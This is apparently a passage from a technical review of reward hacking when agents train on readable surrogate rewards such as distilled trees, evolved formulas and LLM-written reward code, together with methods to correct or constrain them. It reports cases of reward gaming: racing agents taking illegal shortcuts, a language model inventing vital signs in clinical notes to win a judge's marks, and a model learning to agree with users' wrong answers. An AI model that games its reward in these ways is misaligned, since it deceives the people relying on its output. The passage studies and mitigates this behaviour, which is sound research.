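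With accurate ratings and a fixed tree, the learned reward rose steadily in every task, and the gold return rose with it, showing no general collapse. The new agents finished level with the pilot agent on Pendulum and RoboCar and slightly below it on LunarLander and FoodLava. Ratings from 62 people produced almost equally good results on Pendulum and LunarLander, which the participants had ranked as easier to judge, but led to the failures already described on RoboCar and FoodLava.

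In FoodLava, Bewley and Lecue compared the tree's total reward for each run with the gold total. The two rose together, both for the recordings and for the runs of agents trained on the tree, but less closely for the agents' runs. Some of these agents stopped below the food, inside the tree's oversized leaf. The tree was therefore less reliable on the behaviour of agents trained on it, even though the maze had only two position coordinates and the tree only nine leaves.

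When the tree instead learned from the new agent's own runs, with the same program giving feedback, final returns were slightly higher on Pendulum and FoodLava and slightly lower on the other two. In the first runs with one person's feedback, the gold return gradually fell once the tree stopped changing. These experiments show that reward hacking can develop when an agent trains on a tree's rewards, but none included a reward network, so they don't show whether a network would have done better.

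### Reward formulas found by search

*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* evolves reward formulas by mutation and recombination, without human comparisons or a reward network to imitate. Each learner in a population trains a neural policy on its own formula, which combines operators such as cosine, maximum and "equal to" in at most three layers. After every generation, the learners with the highest total score from the environment pass on their formulas. A second group of policies evolves by random changes to their weights and uses no reward formula. Both groups share their recorded experience.

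The simulated robot tests in the MuJoCo physics engine used 50 learners in total, five random seeds and 150 million frames. Agents trained only on the evolved formulas did poorly on all four robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Swimmer). Combining these agents with agents trained by evolution clearly beat evolution alone on three of the four, so the formulas helped even though they were not enough on their own.

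Simpler games gave better results. In PixelCopter and Catcher, agents trained only on the formulas reached the maximum score. They mostly outperformed agents trained with Curiosity, which rewards surprising experiences using three neural networks with 5,634 parameters. But Curiosity is a weak stand-in for a reward network because it was designed to encourage exploration, not to represent what people want.

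One PixelCopter formula has only 22 operations, but it is hard to see what it rewards. It takes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next block, and its last lines combine a tenth of the agent's action with a test of whether two unrelated expressions are equal. The researchers say they cannot call it interpretable. A search that selects for short, high-scoring formulas can return one that is short enough to print but impossible to check against what anyone intended.

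The experiment cannot measure reward hacking, because training uses G. If a formula rewards useless behaviour, the agent gets a low score and the search drops the formula. This check is missing when people distil a surrogate once and then train on it with G hidden. In MuJoCo, three layers of simple operators weren't enough to teach a robot to run, even though the search used G to choose the formulas.

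### Rewards written as code

In more recent work, a language model writes the reward as a program. The code can be as readable as a small tree and can express conditions that would take a tree many splits. *GRACE* gives the model examples of expert and random behaviour and asks for a function that scores the expert's states higher. Over many rounds, the model revises functions that fail to separate the two. Like a directly learned tree, the code is fitted to data about good behaviour, without a reward network in between. Even a function that separates expert from random behaviour may fail on the states a newly trained agent reaches, because neither kind of data need contain them, a gap also seen earlier with the Mirage reward.

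*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results. The agents drove in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and the only instruction was to win races while obeying the usual rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and agents trained on five of them. A second model watched the agents in pairs and judged which drove better. One of the researchers then described the winner's faults, and the first model used that description to write the next ten reward functions.

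Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, which was trained on a reward that experts had refined by hand. Some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so the team disqualified any agent that spent longer off the track, or longer touching other cars, than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Method | Runs ending in a valid agent | Runs ending in an agent that beat Sophy |
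|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, with a person's feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with a person's feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, with a language model's feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A readable reward can train an agent to play at the highest level. It can also fail in a way that looks like reward hacking, since taking a shortcut gains places in the race but breaks the rules the person asked for. It is unclear how many of the disqualified agents were exploiting their reward, because some may have just driven badly. The final agents also trained five times as long as the candidate agents used to choose the rewards, so the selection could miss a fault that appears only late in training.

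Some of the rewards were much closer than others to the expert-designed reward for Sophy, but closeness hardly predicted how well an agent raced. Its correlation with finishing position, where lower is better, was −0.18. An engineer who screened these rewards by their similarity to a trusted one would therefore have learned little about how well the agents would race.

Ma and colleagues also ran a quick check before training. They scored each new reward by how often it agreed with the preferences collected so far, and kept the best five of the ten. They later tested how well this kind of score predicts which of two trained agents the judge will prefer, and found it clearly better than guessing only when it was based on about 100 preferences. The main experiment collected ten per round, so the filter probably made little difference there. For a distilled surrogate, R could solve this shortage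 by labeling as many pairs of clips as an engineer wants, but the score would then measure agreement with R and would not detect R's own mistakes.

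## Correcting the surrogate during training

An agent trained on S tends to end up in states where nobody has checked S. The obvious response is to collect those states, correct S on them and train again. How much this helps depends on where the correct values come from.

### Refitting to R or to G

Suppose the agent reaches three new states, and the distiller gives each its own leaf when refitting S.

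| State | S before | R | G | S refitted to R | S refitted to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In state A, the surrogate S was a poor copy of the original reward network R, and either method fixes it. In state B, S and R share an error, so refitting S to R doesn't remove it, however often the distiller repeats the process. In state C, S was right and R was wrong, perhaps because a large leaf had averaged out R's error. Refitting makes S match R again, which brings the exploit back.

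Refitting to R takes almost no human effort, since R can score any number of states. Most of the work is training a new agent after each refit. If S overrates twenty separate regions and each new agent settles in one of them, finding them all could take twenty training runs. Refitting to G takes the same runs plus human judgments. People usually compare whole clips, so a label shows which clip is better but not which step S scored wrongly.

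Neither method has been tested directly, because no control study appears to have trained agents on a distilled reward. The nearest evidence on refitting trees to G comes from the reruns in which Bewley and Lecue spread one person's ratings over more of the training, but those trees were not distilled from a reward network. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* confirms that splitting by preference error is again the better choice if the new labels are comparisons.

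*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps a faulty handwritten reward and adds a learned correction to it. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and the method collects new comparisons between the agent's runs and those of a reference policy. A neural network g then learns the correction.

The comparisons alone leave open what g should change. If the reward gives 10 to one run and 6 to another, but people prefer the second, g could raise the second or lower the first. With g summed over each run, the method therefore minimises

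prediction loss + λ₁ × (average g² on pairs the original reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² on the preferred run in pairs it ranks wrongly).

The λ₁ term discourages changes where the reward already works. The λ₂ term pushes g to lower the overrated run's score rather than raise the other's, which suits rewards that are too generous. Both weights shrink over the rounds, in case the reward has other faults. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons.

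An engineer could correct S in the same way, but S + g would contain a neural network again, so nobody could read it. Distilling g into a second small tree might keep the sum readable, but it would add another approximation.

### Choosing which outputs to label

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which outputs people should label when they can label only a few. Their method, *envelope sampling*, corrects the surrogate before the main training run. They tested it on language models, using another language model (a judge) to score each answer as the surrogate, rather than a distilled reward network.

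Like the earlier example with 10,000 possible answers, their setting has a penalty of weight τ for moving away from the original policy π₀, so the trained policy weights outputs exponentially by reward. They call 1/τ the *optimisation pressure*. Let S′ be the surrogate after correction. Regret here means how far the policy trained on S′ falls short of one trained on G, counting both the gold reward and the penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

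regret ≤ C × V / (2τ).

V is the label error, the variance of G − S′ over the outputs that the labelling rule picks. A constant error adds nothing to V, because it does not change the policy. C, the *coverage factor*, is the largest ratio of the probability that a policy gives an output to the probability that the labelling rule picks that output. This maximum covers all outputs and the policies trained on every mixture of S′ and G, from pure S′ to pure G.

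The regret equals a weighted integral of the variance of G − S′ under each policy along the path from S′ to G, with weights that average one half. The bound follows because each of these variances is at most C times the variance on the labelled outputs.

The usual practice is to label outputs from the current policy, and the bound shows how this can go wrong. Suppose π₀ produces a bad answer once in 1,000 times, and S overrates it by 1. There is about a 90 per cent chance that a random sample of 100 labelled outputs won't include it. V is only about 0.001, so S looks accurate. But if the trained policy gives the bad answer 90 per cent of the time, C is at least 900, and C × V is about 0.9. A labelling rule that picked the bad answer half the time would reduce the ratio for that answer to at most 2.

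Nobody knows in advance which answers are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that G and S′ both lie within a certain distance of S, which they concede is usually impossible to verify. For each output, they take the reward within that distance that favours it most, and calculate how often a policy trained on that reward would produce the output. The envelope is these maximum probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other labelling rule has a smaller worst-case coverage factor.

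The envelope depends only on π_S, the policy trained on the uncorrected surrogate. An output with probability p under π_S gets labelled with probability proportional to p × w(p), where

w(p) = 1 / (p + (1 − p) exp(−σ/τ)) and σ = min(M / √(p(1 − p)), D).

M limits the typical size of the surrogate's error, and D limits how much the error differs between any two outputs. The weight w is larger for rarer outputs. If π_S gives two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and σ/τ is 3, the envelope gives them probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41.

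To sample from the envelope, an engineer can draw outputs from π_S and keep each with probability exp(−D/τ) × w(p). This takes little compute when D/τ is moderate, but in the researchers' small simulations the expected number of draws per accepted output ranged from 1.02 to more than 10⁴⁵. The alternative is to train a policy on S plus a bonus of τ log w(p). That worked in the simulations, but nobody has yet shown that it scales to neural language models.

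### Two experiments with envelope labels

In the first experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The surrogate was a larger model, Qwen3-8B, that scored how complete each note was. It gave credit for recorded vital signs, even invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the surrogate gave full marks to a note that invented figures for five vital signs, including a blood pressure of 120/80.

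GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the gold labels because physicians could not review thousands of notes. Another model read eight labelled notes and rewrote the surrogate's scoring instructions. Qwen3-4B then trained on the new scores. The table gives averages over three repeats. Before training, gold quality was 0.651, and 1.6 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality after 64 updates | Three or more invented signs | Quality after 128 updates | Three or more invented signs |
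|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Model trained on the surrogate | 0.680 | 0.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Training with labels from the original model made the notes worse. Envelope labels prevented this, but the final quality was barely higher than at the start. The rewritten instructions help explain the difference. Those based on envelope labels required the minimum score for any invented number, while those based on the original model's notes only capped or reduced the score.

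The second experiment used trivia questions, 58 of which had a verified answer. A user suggested a wrong answer, and Qwen3.8-27B had to choose between that answer and the right one. The surrogate rewarded agreement with the user. Because each question had only two answers, the researchers could calculate the trained policy exactly. The model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time before training, and training on the surrogate at an optimisation pressure of 4 would raise this to 37.7 per cent. The researchers corrected S by replacing its score with G on every labelled answer.

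| Source of labels | Error after 256 labels | Average draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | at least 14,200 |
| Model trained on the surrogate | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from labelling the outputs of a policy trained on S, which doesn't require the envelope formula. In the clinical test, this simpler method did at least as well as the envelope, and 17 of the 24 notes each method picked were the same. The formula matters more when S overrates several outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs that S scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the trained policy concentrated on the first, so labelling its outputs did little to correct S on the others. Regret stayed above 3.4 after 64 labels, compared with less than 0.2 for the envelope. The envelope also covers good outputs that S underrates,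 which a policy trained on S avoids.

### What carries over to control

The practical lesson carries over more easily than the mathematics. An engineer could train a trial agent on S, have people judge a sample of its common and rare runs, correct S, and then train a fresh agent. This requires one extra training run and a few labels. Using R instead of people would remove the need for human labels but correct only the errors in S that R doesn't share.

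The bound depends on the penalty for moving away from π₀, which many control agents train without. As τ approaches zero, C × V / (2τ) can grow without limit. The proof also assumes a policy that a control agent may be unable to reach in a random environment. A language model chooses every word of its answer, but a control agent chooses only its actions and cannot make a favorable gust of wind more likely.

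The probabilities also cause a problem, because any single long run has a tiny one. Unless D/τ is large, w(p) is almost the same for all long runs, and the envelope reduces to sampling runs from the trial agent. With a tree, an engineer could instead count how often the agent visits each leaf and take extra labels from the rarely visited ones. That would be a new method, without the original's proof or experimental support.

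### Limiting how far the policy moves

Another option is to leave S uncorrected and keep the agent near states where S is known to work. *Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee for this. Let r be the correlation between S and G over the states and actions that a reference policy π₀ visits. Let a policy's *gain* under a reward be how far its average reward per visit exceeds that of π₀, in units of the standard deviation of that reward under π₀. Then

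gain under G ≥ (1/r) × (gain under S − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The χ² divergence measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Each state and action has a ratio, which is π's share of visits to it divided by π₀'s share. χ² is the average of this ratio over π's visits, minus 1. If π spends half its time in a region that takes up 1 per cent of π₀'s time, and divides the rest in the same proportions as π₀, χ² is about 24. With r = 0.9, the policy must then gain more than 2.1 standard deviations under S before the formula guarantees any gain under G. The formula gives no guarantee if π visits a state and action that π₀ never visits.

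*Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO) trains an agent on S minus a multiple of √χ². A second network estimates the ratio of visits by learning to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. The more common penalty compares the policies' actions in each state, but small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time led to very different blood glucose levels.

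The table shows median gold returns over five runs in three control tasks with hand-written training rewards. In the traffic task, some cars are self-driving and the training reward increases with average speed, which an agent can raise by blocking the on-ramps. In the pandemic task, the training reward omits the political cost of lockdowns. In the glucose task, the training reward is higher for cheaper treatment.

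| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on movement | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Gold reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The visit penalty prevented reward hacking in all three tasks, but in the pandemic task it also kept the agent far from the best available policy. These results use the penalty weight that gave the highest gold return, and an engineer could not identify that weight without access to G.

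For a distilled reward, the policy that supplied the states in X is a natural choice of π₀, because the distiller measured fidelity on those states. Evaluating R on them gives the correlation between S and R, but the guarantee requires the correlation between S and G. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a distilled surrogate.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further. They assume that G could be any reward with correlation r to the training reward on π₀'s visits, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these. If m is the policy's gain under S, the worst-case gain is

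r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Their linear version considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of named features, and it shows which weights would lower the policy's score most. The scores below are relative to the reference policy, which scores 0. "Worst case" is the lowest average reward a policy could receive under any reward function with the assumed correlation.

| Method | Traffic, gold | Traffic, worst case | Pandemic, gold | Pandemic, worst case |
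|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.91 | −19,600 | −1.04 | −5,310,000 |
| ORPO, visit ratios trained for longer | 10.26 | −13,500 | 1.18 | −4,460,000 |
| Robust | 12.70 | −268 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Robust, linear | 16.46 | −11,900 | 3.65 | −682,000 |

The robust method's lead in the worst case is expected, since it maximises worst-case performance. Its gold score was higher than ORPO's on the pandemic task but lower on two others, traffic and a small gridworld about watering tomatoes (4.56 against 6.28 in the gridworld). The linear version gave the best balance on those two tasks.

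For the robust traffic policy, the most harmful weights were 0.01 on speed, 0.02 on acceleration and 0.96 on the gap between cars, so an engineer would check the gap first. But this check covers only the listed features. When Liu and colleagues added features from the true reward, such as commuting time, the linear policy's worst case under weighted sums of features fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in the traffic task and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic task.

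The engineer must also guess the correlation r. On the traffic task, an agent trained with r = 0.3 had a worst case of −268 when the true correlation was 0.3, while one trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of about −95,000. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

A reward tree almost fits the linear version of the method, since each leaf can count as a feature and its value as a weight. The method requires nonnegative weights, so it would need some adaptation. The adapted method, which is also untested, could protect against wrong leaf values but not against threshold exploits, because two states in the same leaf receive the same reward whatever the leaf values are.

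### Discounting rewards that models disagree on

A reward may be less reliable where several models' estimates of it differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble of networks gives differing estimates of an action's long-run value, or when three programs standing in for human annotators assign the action different rewards. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents on gridworlds and simulated robots than with nine other training methods.

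The method assumes that a reward's error is small wherever the models' disagreement is small. This assumption fails when all the models make the same mistake. For example, Kalra and Brown's tree and network both missed the edge of the CartPole track, so they would have agreed there. On a language-model task, Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

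The simplest version with a distilled surrogate is to put R and S on the same scale, then train on whichever is lower in each state.

| Case | R | S | G | Lower of R and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R has a narrow loophole that S averages away | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| S averages away a real hazard | −10 | 0.1 | −10 | −10 |
| S averages away a rare but real success | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| R and S share an error | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

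Taking the minimum of the original reward R and the surrogate reward S removes the loophole and keeps the penalty for the hazard, while neither reward does both alone. But the minimum also discards the reward for a rare success, and it fails where R and S both overrate a state. Such shared errors are likely because S learned from R. Disagreement between the two shows where S copies R poorly, but R is only sometimes wrong about what people want in those states.

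Using the minimum also puts R back into training, so an engineer can no longer read the whole reward. But the reward is never higher than S, so a low cap that someone has inspected in S still holds. No control study appears to have tested this combination.

### Repairing the tree itself

A soft boundary can lead an agent out of the wrong part of a leaf. In the earlier example, the food starts at position 8, but the tree's reward jumps from 0.15 to 0.85 at 7.5, so an agent can stop there. With soft routing and a sharpness of 2, the reward keeps rising, from 0.50 at 7.5 to 0.66 at 8 and 0.82 at 9, so the agent has a reason to continue. Around a hazard, the same blending weakens the penalty just inside the dangerous region. Kalra and Brown tested soft outputs only on directly learned trees.

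Requiring a minimum amount of data in each leaf guards against values that rest on one odd observation. In the aircraft-chasing tree of Bewley and colleagues, a minimum number of time steps could not remove the misleading leaf 13 without risking the low-altitude leaf, which sets a useful altitude limit. A minimum of two flights would remove leaf 13 and keep the low-altitude leaf, because leaf 13 drew on one flight and the low-altitude leaf on four. A distiller can also fill a sparse leaf by generating more states inside its boundaries and scoring them with R, though some of those states may be physically impossible.

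When people see an agent exploiting a leaf, they can split that leaf without changing the rest of the tree. In Bewley and Lecue's tree-growing method, a split changes only the rewards of the two new leaves. For the LunarLander agent that crashed, an engineer could add a test for descent speed to the leaf for states near the ground. Retraining a neural network on a few states, by contrast, can change its output on others.

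A local edit can change the agent's behaviour everywhere, because the agent compares each leaf with all the others. If the distiller later refits S to R, the edit will disappear unless the program stores it as a fixed rule. The closest tests of such repairs are language-model experiments in which Beigi and colleagues deleted suspect features.

Some faults can be caught before any agent trains. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box of states, so a program can check each leaf against human-written rules. For CartPole, one rule might be that the reward for an upright pole must be lower when the cart is beyond 2.4 units than when it is at the centre. Kalra and Brown's tree would have failed this check. The same program could list important features that the tree never tests. Farooq and Iqbal's checks on policy trees with about 1,800 leaves suggest that size need not prevent such checks,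 but they tested which actions a tree selects, not what an agent would learn from a reward.

These rules add knowledge about G without new comparisons, so they can expose errors that R and S share. They cover only the faults someone thought to write down. A tree can also pass every check on single states and still reward an agent for moving in a loop.
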